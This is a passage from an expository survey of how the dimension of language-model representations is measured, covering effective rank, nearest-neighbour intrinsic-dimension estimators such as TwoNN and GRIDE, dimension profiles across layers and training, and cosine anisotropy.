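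Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than feed-forward outputs in every row. They also have a lower effective rank than the residual stream, except in two of the Qwen3 rows, where the residual stream's is lower. Outlier coordinates are one possible cause. Effective rank also depends on the choice of text. In the two Qwen3-8B rows, the residual stream's effective rank is over a third lower on code than on Chinese text.

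Sampling error is not a serious concern with 10 million tokens. Five separate samples of that size, taken from the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, gave an average effective rank of 2,523.2 out of 4,096, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Samples of equal size could all be too low by the same amount, but this bias should be small here because each sample has over 2,000 tokens per coordinate. Even if every 1,000 tokens counted as only 10 independent ones, each sample would still have about 24 independent tokens per coordinate. Elsewhere the paper gives 2,506 for the same layer and type of activation. That gap is about 40 times the standard deviation, so a difference in data or preparation probably matters more than sampling error.

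An effective rank of 60% is "low" only compared with the other activations. Computing effective rank from singular values gives high numbers, and the participation ratio of the same activations could be far smaller. A test of the model's predictions by Wang and colleagues still supports the comparison. They kept only the largest directions of one activation type and measured how much performance this recovered, relative to setting that activation to zero. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

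They trace much of the effect to the attention step's output matrix, a learned matrix that multiplies the combined output of the attention heads. The variance of the attention output along any direction is the product of how much the heads' output varies along the corresponding direction and how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks it. In the directions with the most variance, the spectrum mostly follows the variance of the heads' output. The decline in the tail comes mainly from the matrix, which shrinks those directions.

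The low effective rank is a practical problem for interpretability researchers who train sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Dictionary entries that never become active, called "dead" entries, are more common when the activations have a low effective rank. In one comparison at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of the entries were dead for attention outputs and 0.06% for the residual stream. In a dictionary of a million entries, initialising the entries in the subspace spanned by the largest principal directions and using a different optimiser together reduced the proportion of dead entries from 87% to below 1%.

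But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, the residual stream had almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634), but 46% of entries were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. They leave the causal mechanism open.

Another measure of dimension is the number of directions needed to capture a set share of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues used a separate embedding model to turn 750 metaphors per topic into vectors, and needed 60 to 110 directions to capture 90% of the variance. The first two directions accounted for only 25–41% of it, so a two-dimensional plot of these responses leaves out most of the variation. The vectors represent the finished texts, not the activations of the models that wrote them, so these counts can't be compared directly with those for a model's layers.

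## Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The variance spectrum measures only straight directions, so it overstates the dimension of a curved shape such as a coiled spring. Estimators of intrinsic dimension avoid this by comparing each point only with its nearest neighbours, because a small piece of a smooth surface is almost flat. They give the correct dimension for simple shapes, but researchers disagree about what they measure in a language model.

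### From ball volumes to the TwoNN estimator

The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power of the dimension. If the density of points is constant, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, a ball has to grow only slightly to include another neighbour, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the nearest.

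Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used this fact to build the TwoNN estimator. It needs two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second-nearest. The ball of radius r₂ has one other point inside it, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/m)^d. So if μ is the ratio r₂/r₁,

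P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

The density doesn't appear in this formula, so it can differ between regions as long as it is roughly constant within each small ball. The formula also implies that ln μ has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

d ≈ n / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ).

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.08 and 1.15. The logarithms add up to 0.543, so the estimate is 5/0.543, or about 9.2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio. The estimate is then ln 2/ln(median), which is 7.3 here. Five points are too few for a reliable answer, because the standard error is roughly d/√n, or about 4 for five independent points and 0.1 for 10,000.

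Facco and colleagues fitted a line instead of summing logarithms. By the formula above, plotting −ln P(μ > m) against ln m gives a straight line through the origin with slope d, and they estimated the probabilities from the ranks of the ratios. With 2,500 points each, the fit gave 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose faces wrap round to the opposite side. For a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme points it gave only 6.05, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Leaving out the largest 10% of ratios raised this to 22.16 and barely changed the other two results. Leaving them out of the sum of logarithms, however, inflates that estimate by about a third, even when the data follow the formula exactly.

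### Larger neighbourhoods and the search for a plateau

The Levina-Bickel estimator, published in 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. If Tᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d ≈ (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)].

The reasoning is the same as before, except that k − 1 points now lie at random inside the ball of radius Tₖ. For distances of 1.00, 1.05, 1.09 and 1.12, the estimate is 3/0.205, or about 14.6. Using more neighbours makes each point's estimate less variable. To get one number for the whole dataset, researchers usually average the reciprocals of the points' estimates and invert the result. With k = 2 this is TwoNN, so the five ratios above give 9.2 again. Averaging the five estimates directly would give 11.3.

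*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRIDE, which lets researchers vary the scale at which they estimate dimension. It typically compares the distance from a point to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th. A ball reaching the 2k-th neighbour holds twice as many neighbours as one reaching the k-th, so in d dimensions the ratio of the distances should be around 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. With k = 1, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN. For larger k, no simple formula gives the best estimate of d, so software searches for the value that maximises the likelihood. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows how to attach a confidence interval to this estimate.

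A researcher then repeats the estimate at several values of k and looks for a range over which it stays about the same. These numbers are invented:

| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 19 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The plateau is at about 10. The higher values at small k could come from noise, and the drop at 32 could come from neighbourhoods so large that they reach the edge of the data. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) chooses k this way, separately for each model and training checkpoint.

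Facco and colleagues varied the scale by taking smaller samples, which pushes neighbours further apart. They scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2, the plane's true dimension. With more points it rose, because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate.

Plateaus are less informative in high dimensions because the distance to the k-th neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/d). The 64th neighbour is about 8 times as far away as the nearest in two dimensions, but only about 1.5 times as far in ten. If a layer's estimate stays near 10 from the first neighbour to the 64th, it has been stable only over a narrow range of distances.

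### What makes the estimates go wrong

These estimators assume that the density is constant within each neighbourhood and that the points are independent samples. They also need neighbours close enough for the surface to look flat, but not so close that noise dominates. Real activations can violate all of these conditions.

**Noise** usually raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space, then added noise. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99 instead of 1. A larger k helps with noise but requires constant density over a larger region. *intRinsic* (2021), a paper on a software package for these methods, also describes this trade-off.

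Curvature can distort the estimate when neighbours are far apart. In a sparse sample of a rolled-up sheet, a point's nearest neighbour may lie on the next turn of the roll, and the estimator then counts the gap between turns as an extra direction. Collecting more points reduces this problem but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

**Duplicates** lower the estimate. If two texts are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Suppose 10,000 texts have a true dimension of 10, but 1% of them have a near-duplicate that makes their ratio 100. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, compared with an average of 0.1 for the other texts, so the estimate falls to about 6.9. Researchers should remove near-duplicates, including texts that share a template, before estimating the dimension.

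Dependent samples change what the estimate describes. If the rows are tokens and each token's nearest neighbours come from its own document, the estimate reflects variation within documents. Even when the texts are independent, two points can share a neighbour, so their distance ratios are not fully independent. Denti and colleagues consider this a minor problem because earlier work found that removing shared neighbours barely changed the estimate.

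Having too few samples is the most serious problem in high dimensions. Suppose 5,000 points fill a ball evenly. The table shows how large a neighbourhood around the centre must be to contain one point on average, along with the typical ratio of the distances to the two nearest points.

| Dimension | Neighbourhood radius, as a share of the whole ball's | Median of r₂/r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.41 |
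| 10 | 43% | 1.07 |
| 50 | 84% | 1.014 |
| 100 | 92% | 1.007 |

Even in ten dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is not very close. Keeping neighbours equally close requires a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a higher-dimensional space made little difference, so the width of a layer does not cause this error.

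### The argument that these estimates do not track intrinsic dimension

Researchers often respond to this bias by calling the estimate a lower bound and comparing only its rise and fall across layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the rise and fall can be wrong. They define the dimension as d if the share of the data inside a ball of radius r falls as r^d when the ball shrinks towards a point.

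The argument relies on most network layers being Lipschitz, which means that a layer can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor L. A ball of radius r around an input therefore maps into a ball of radius Lr around the output. The output ball contains at least as much of the data as the input ball, so its share can't shrink faster as r goes to zero, and L makes no difference in this limit. The dimension can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise. Standard attention is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs, which is enough for the argument to apply.

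Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, kept the last token's vector at each layer and applied GRIDE at six scales, from k = 1 to k = 32. The estimates increased in all three models, especially in the early layers. A constant bias would not produce an increase if the true dimension stayed the same or fell.

For language models they make a stronger claim, that the true dimension is exactly zero. A vocabulary is finite and each prompt has a finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. A finite sample has dimension zero because a small enough ball around any text's vector contains no other text's vector. If the true dimension is zero, an estimate of 10 is too high, so the usual caveat that such estimates are lower bounds does not hold.

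Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what makes the estimates rise. The closest match was the entropy of the variance spectrum, which rose in early layers and fell in later ones much as the estimates did. They suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is spread across straight directions. Their evidence is the resemblance between the curves, and they leave a formal explanation to future work. Width can't explain the rise, because it is 4,096 in every layer of all three models. The average cosine similarity between prompts was also nearly constant across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors did get longer, and distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios towards 1. But length can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every vector's length doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged.

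The proof shows that a rising estimate cannot reflect a rise in exact dimension, but the estimates may still be useful at a finite scale. For example, 100 points on a strip of length 1 and width 0.001 are about 0.01 apart, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN should give about 1. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The exact dimension was 2 all along, but the layer has changed how the points are arranged. Facco and colleagues had already argued that the dimension in the limit of infinite data is often irrelevant. In their example of a large molecule, every atom can move slightly in three directions, but only a few combined movements are large enough to matter.

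Nearest-neighbour estimates remain usable as descriptions of neighbour distances at a stated scale, but an estimate of 10 is not good evidence that ten variables are enough to describe a layer. Comparisons between layers or models are reasonable if the texts, sample size and k are the same, and Schulte and Rügamer recommend also reporting a measure based on entropy. They also propose checking that any new estimator meant to recover the exact dimension gives estimates that do not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network.

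### Linear and neighbour-based estimates on the same model

Estimates based on neighbours are often far lower than those based on the variance spectrum. In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) computed both kinds of estimate for 10,000 Wikipedia texts in BGE-large, a search model that turns each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The participation ratio was 158, while the Levina-Bickel estimate with two neighbours was 10.6. An earlier estimate of about 16 came from vectors they had first projected onto fewer directions.

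The paper gives two explanations for the gap between the participation ratio and the neighbour-based estimate. The first is that the participation ratio is sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues, which is unlikely because the ratio depends mainly on the large ones. The second is more convincing. The participation ratio describes the whole cloud of points, while the neighbour-based estimate describes small regions. Texts on many different topics could form clusters separated in many directions, with only a few directions of variation inside each cluster. The gap therefore doesn't show that all the texts lie on one smooth, curved surface. Some of the gap may also come from the downward bias of neighbour-based estimates.

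The larger number is the relevant one for linear compression, but Ray Barman and colleagues want to know how often a search returns the wrong text because a similar one is nearby. They use the local estimate because these errors happen between neighbours. They declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found a similar gap within single texts, using each token's vector as a row. Their main estimator, which is based on how points connect at different scales, gave an intrinsic dimension of about 10, and they suggest a linear dimension of about 60. They obtained the linear figure indirectly, by finding the number of principal directions whose share of the variance correlated best with the intrinsic dimension across texts. They compared four estimators, and TwoNN agreed least with the others, although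 all the correlations were above 0.45. The estimates varied so much for short texts that they excluded any under 150 tokens. Scientific writing had the lowest dimension, at about 8, and fiction and opinion writing the highest, at about 10.5.

### Which properties of language each dimension follows

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested whether the two kinds of dimension respond to different properties of text. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 word categories and 50 possible words for each. In one dataset, they chose the word for each category independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring choices together in groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3 independent choices but kept the frequency of each word the same. They also made a copy of each dataset with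 the words in each sentence shuffled, which destroys the sentence's meaning.

One study used 10,000 sentences at a time and kept the last token's vector from nine models, including seven Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. It estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and linear dimension as the number of principal directions needed for 99% of the variance. The linear dimension was around 1,000 and grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension was around 10 and did not depend on width. A 99% cut-off counts many directions with little variance, so some of the growth with width may come from the choice of measure.

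Both dimensions rose with the number of free choices, but shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one. Lee and colleagues also compressed each dataset with gzip, a standard file compressor, to measure how varied its wording was regardless of meaning. The compressed size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with linear dimension in seven of the nine models, and of 0.47 and −0.50 in the other two, both small Pythia models. Its correlations with intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text, while intrinsic dimension reflects the words' combined meaning. The drop in intrinsic dimension after shuffling appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, shortly before the models' scores on language tasks began to rise, which supports the idea that the drop depends on something learned.

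Differences in the final word may also explain part of this result. The unshuffled sentences always end with a word for a job, while the shuffled ones can end with any word in the sentence. Since the measurements use the last token, shuffling produces many more groups of vectors with different final words. This could increase the number of directions across the whole dataset and reduce the variation among close neighbours. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Cheng and colleagues found a similar drop when they shuffled natural sentences, whose last words vary anyway. Ending every sentence, shuffled or not, with the same word would be a simple test.

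The intrinsic dimension is also not a direct count of the free choices. In trained models, the estimates for the datasets with 12 and 3 free choices differed by about 25, more than the total number of choices. A choice among 50 words is not a single coordinate, so there was no reason to expect an exact match.

Shuffling moved the two kinds of dimension in opposite directions, which makes it harder to explain neighbour-based estimates entirely by the spread of variance. But the 99% cut-off depends heavily on small eigenvalues, while the entropy that Schulte and Rügamer used depends more on large ones. Measuring that entropy on the shuffled sentences would be a more direct test. The link with meaning may also depend on what the rows are. Pedashenko and colleagues, who used the tokens of one text as rows, found that their estimates changed little when they destroyed a text's meaning but kept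 its pattern of repeated words.

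## How dimension changes across layers and during training

A dimension profile plots the dimension of a model's representations against depth or training time. The results below conflict on whether lower dimension means better abstraction. It is often interpreted that way because a network that has extracted what matters can discard the rest. Most of the results are correlations. Where researchers did intervene, they usually changed the text, the training method or the architecture and then measured the dimension, so these experiments show what affects dimension without testing its effects.

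### The peak in the middle layers

Valeriani and colleagues published profiles of this kind in 2023, mostly for transformers trained on images and proteins. According to Cheng and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension in those profiles peaked early, then fell into a valley and sometimes peaked again. Valeriani and colleagues placed the crucial semantic processing in the valley, which fits the common reading. However, they tested only one language model on one dataset.

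Cheng and colleagues tested five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. From each of three text collections they drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words and punctuation marks. They kept the vector of each sequence's last token and used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of these vectors, 10,000 at a time. In four models, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Doubling or halving the neighbourhood size k barely changed the curves.

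Two controls connect the peak to something the models learned. On shuffled text, which keeps the word frequencies, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and across Pythia's checkpoints (copies saved during training), the peak grew as training went on. The architecture and the word frequencies therefore can't explain the peak by themselves. Shuffling changes the text and doesn't directly manipulate the dimension, so it doesn't show that a high dimension helps the model.

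Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers, or probes, on each layer's vectors to find out what the layers at the peak represent. Around the peak, the probes got worse at judging a sentence's length and recognising which words it contained. They reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting two swapped neighbouring words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced at random. The accuracy of classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments also levelled off within the peak. This suggests that abstraction happens at high dimension, whereas the common reading links it to low dimension. But accuracy on these tasks mostly stayed high in later layers, where the dimension had fallen, so the model can evidently keep the information at a lower dimension after it first becomes easy to extract at the peak.

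The link to language-modelling quality is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared the peaks with each model's average surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak went with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but less reliably (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 points aren't independent because they come from only five models, and three of them are from OPT, which has an unusually late peak. The models also differ in training data and tokeniser.

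The shape of the curve may have a simpler explanation. At layer 0 in most of these models, all sequences that end in "the" have the same vector. Attention then adds context, which spreads those vectors in many directions. Near the output, the vectors have to encode the next token, and many different contexts are followed by the same few tokens, so the vectors move back together. Any network that turns a last word into a next-word prediction might therefore have a peak in dimension between its first and last layers, even without a special stage of abstraction. Measuring the dimension only among sequences with the same last word would help test this. Schulte and Rügamer's objection to nearest-neighbour estimates also applies to this peak.

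### The peak and the model's answer

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) examined whether the peak coincides with the layer where a model settles on an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and estimated the intrinsic dimension at the last token of each prompt. To see what a model would answer at a given layer, they skipped the remaining layers and converted that layer's residual stream into token scores, a method called the logit lens.

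The dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose and then fell. In most models, the accuracy of these early answers jumped at or shortly after the peak. The rise and fall appeared only when a model ended up well above baseline accuracy. In the residual stream, the dimension changed more gradually.

Joshi and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The jump in accuracy may also come later than the decision. The logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in the output layer's format, so an earlier layer could already contain the answer in a different form. Training a separate probe on each layer would help to show whether it does.

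When the larger Pythia models did arithmetic without answer options, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point instead of a peak. These measurements used the residual stream, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. Either way, a peak in dimension isn't a reliable sign of where an answer forms.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), found that dimension both falls and rises during pretraining. They studied checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). For each checkpoint, they computed the effective rank and the decay exponent from the final layer's last-token vectors for 15,000 web texts. They call their effective rank RankMe, but their formula uses eigenvalues, so its values aren't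 comparable with those of the singular-value version.

The effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up. After 1,000 steps, the larger OLMo-2 model still responded to prompts by repeating a word or phrase. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold before falling again as the variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The intermediate layers went through the same phases. There may be more than three phases, since the larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

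Different abilities improved in different phases. To measure memorisation of short phrases, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a simple counting model. The counting model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, then counts what followed it there. In 72% of cases this stretch was at most four tokens long. Agreement between the two models peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact without being given options, improved mostly during compression. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to use longer contexts. Another possibility is that rare facts take longer to learn.

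The evidence from language models is again correlational, but Li and colleagues also intervened on a much simpler network, in which one linear layer computes features and another classifies them. This network went through all three phases when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. When the researchers removed either condition, the dimension only grew and then levelled off. Both conditions hold for language models, which have far more tokens in their vocabulary than coordinates in their vectors.

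In this simple network, the common classes separate first and the rare ones later. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, so the network encodes many of the later distinctions along directions that already dominate. The effective rank therefore falls while the network is learning to tell more classes apart. If language models work the same way, compression doesn't necessarily mean they are discarding detail.

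Other causes could produce a similar curve in a real model. The collapse happens while the learning rate is ramping up, and both families later lower it, so the schedule may contribute. A growing outlier coordinate in the last layer could also reduce the effective rank by itself. Recomputing the effective rank without the few largest directions would show whether the rest of the spectrum contracts too.

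### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, through three stages of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, steadily raised the effective rank.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two responses, raised it further.
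- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, steadily lowered it.

As dimension fell during reinforcement learning, the model's range of solutions also narrowed. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more problems from a set of competition maths problems than it had before reinforcement learning when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes the model concentrate on solutions it could already find, though it doesn't show that the lower dimension caused the narrowing.

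The three stages ran in a fixed order on one base model, with different data at each stage. The differences in dimension could therefore come from the data or the order as well as the method. A fairer comparison would apply each method to the same checkpoint with the same maths problems.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a higher effective rank. After fine-tuning, they did better on held-out conversations from the same dataset, but their win rate against models fine-tuned on a different dataset fell from 14% to 9%. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. However, the experiment varied the amount of pretraining,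 which changes many things besides effective rank.

### Local dimension during fine-tuning

The preprint *Less is More* (2025) reports that lower dimension usually accompanies better performance during fine-tuning. It estimates dimension by applying TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each sampled token, typically its 128 nearest neighbours among 60,000 tokens, and averaging the results. Most measurements use the final layer.

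The effect of fine-tuning on local dimension can be specific to text like the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues lowered the local dimension on unseen dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed it by 0.1 or less on Wikipedia and Reddit text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia, by contrast, lowered the dimension there but raised it on Reddit and on the dialogues.

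Another experiment studied grokking, where a model fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, where totals wrap round to 0 at 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. With 10% or 15%, the model never generalised within the 60,000 steps shown, and its local dimension on the training examples rose and then stayed mostly flat. In the runs that generalised, the dimension dropped when accuracy on unseen sums began to rise. *Less is More* calls this a prediction, but "signal" is a better word because the two changes happen at the same time. The signal is still useful because computing the dimension requires no held-out answers.

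In a model that tracks a user's goal during a dialogue, validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches. The local dimension and the number of goal-tracking mistakes kept falling until they levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches, so stopping training based on the loss alone would have been too early.

To study overfitting, the researchers trained BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue. The local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch (one pass through the data), then climbed back to about 8 while the validation loss rose sharply. Stopping at the lowest dimension would have been too early to get the best average score across emotions, which continued to improve until about the third epoch with rare and common emotions weighted equally.

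These curves are averages over four to six training runs, and the grokking experiment used five runs for each amount of data, so the results are unlikely to be due to a single random seed. Changing the share of sums used in training is also an intervention, but it affects both generalisation and dimension, so it doesn't show that one causes the other.

Small-scale noise could also cause such changes. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of RoBERTa's vectors changed the estimated dimension by more than 1, compared with a rise of only about 0.75 in the overfitting experiment. The comparison is rough because that experiment used a different model, but slightly more scatter between neighbours might be enough to produce the rise. Repeating the estimate with more distant neighbours would help rule this out.

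### Feed-forward layers before and after the nonlinearity

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured dimension inside the feed-forward step, which expands each token's vector into a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the model's width. In models they trained from scratch, with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the hidden layer's participation ratio was usually higher after the nonlinear function than before it.

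A nonlinear function can raise the participation ratio without changing the intrinsic dimension. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so their participation ratio is 1. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which bends the segment into an L shape along the two axes. The covariance eigenvalues are then 1/6 and 1/24, and the participation ratio is 25/17, or about 1.5. The intrinsic dimension is still 1 because the result is a bent line.

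During training of a small GPT-2 model at eight hidden-layer widths, higher dimension, measured by the participation ratio after the nonlinearity, was associated with lower validation loss, with correlations of −0.85 to −0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Comparing their changes between consecutive checkpoints would be a stricter test.

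Jha and Reagen also compared the final participation ratio with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, across the eight widths. For models with standard normalisation, the correlations were between −0.89 and −1.00. But wider models usually predict better, and their hidden layers have room for more dimensions. Jha and Reagen found that the participation ratio grows roughly in proportion to the hidden width in the usual design, so much of the correlation may only reflect width.

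Several interventions on the architecture and optimiser changed dimension and performance together. Rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order, kept the participation ratio higher in the middle and deep layers than using no position encoding, and it lowered perplexity from 16.78 to 15.20. The optimiser Muon produced a higher participation ratio in the middle layers than AdamW did, along with lower perplexity. But each intervention affects much more than dimension, so the higher dimension could be a by-product rather than the cause of the better performance.

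More dimensions are not always better. In one comparison of models without the usual normalisation layers, constraining the feed-forward weights to a sphere raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a perplexity of 3.122. Limiting how strongly those weights could stretch a vector gave a ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity of 3.000.

### Does lower dimension mean better abstraction?

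Dimension alone can't measure abstraction. A network that gave every input the same vector would have representations of dimension zero but would have abstracted nothing. Abstraction depends on which differences between inputs a network keeps, and two networks can keep different ones even if their representations have the same dimension.

The correlation between dimension and performance differs in sign between studies, so the results don't support a general rule. Li and colleagues found that SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with the effective rank of the final layer across pretraining checkpoints (−0.62 to −0.89). Jha and Reagen measured hidden layers and found that higher dimension usually went with better performance. Joshi and colleagues compared final-layer dimension with accuracy across models. In the Llama family, lower dimension went with higher accuracy, but the strength of the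 link varied widely between datasets. The link disappeared when they considered all the models that beat the baseline.

Valeriani and colleagues found semantic information in the valley, while Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak. Their methods may partly explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works only if inputs with the same meaning are close together. Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes, which can find one useful direction among many irrelevant ones. Both results could be right if semantic information becomes available at the peak and later layers then rearrange the vectors so that inputs with the same meaning become neighbours.

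In the most direct test, Li and colleagues removed principal directions and measured SciQ accuracy again. SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 directions | With only the top 10 | With only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
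| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely affected accuracy, but keeping only those ten reduced it to chance or below. The models depend on many directions with little variance, which contribute little to a participation ratio. This is strong evidence against treating the leading directions as the abstract content and the rest as noise. It doesn't prove that a high dimension is necessary, because these models had no chance to adapt to losing directions. A better test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty on the dimension of chosen layers, and compare their accuracy.

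## Measuring convergence across inputs within one model

A layer's dimension doesn't show which differences between inputs the network keeps. A more direct approach is to choose inputs that share a property, such as topic, meaning or next word, and test whether the network brings them closer together than other inputs. The main difficulty is that even unrelated inputs can have very similar vectors.

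### How a shared mean inflates cosine similarity

The usual measure is the cosine, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a layer gives four unrelated texts these vectors:

| Text | Activations | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
| B | (3, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25) |
| C | (3, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) |
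| D | (3, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75) |

Every vector has a squared length of 10, and any two have an inner product of 9, so every pair has a cosine of 0.9. All the similarity comes from the first coordinate, which is the same for every text. Centring sets that coordinate to zero, and the cosine of every pair falls to −0.25/0.75, or −1/3.

The −1/3 is a result of centring, so it isn't a finding about the texts either. Centred vectors add up to zero, so their inner products must be negative on average to cancel out the squared lengths. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that the average cosine of K centred vectors of equal length is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever their arrangement. With 1,000 texts it is about −0.001. Abrahao used this average as evidence in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it for this reason. After centring, the useful comparison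 is between pairs that share something and random pairs.

Researchers call representations anisotropic when the average cosine between unrelated inputs is high. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy in two ways, as the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and as the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For many vectors of equal length, the first measure is roughly the square of the second.

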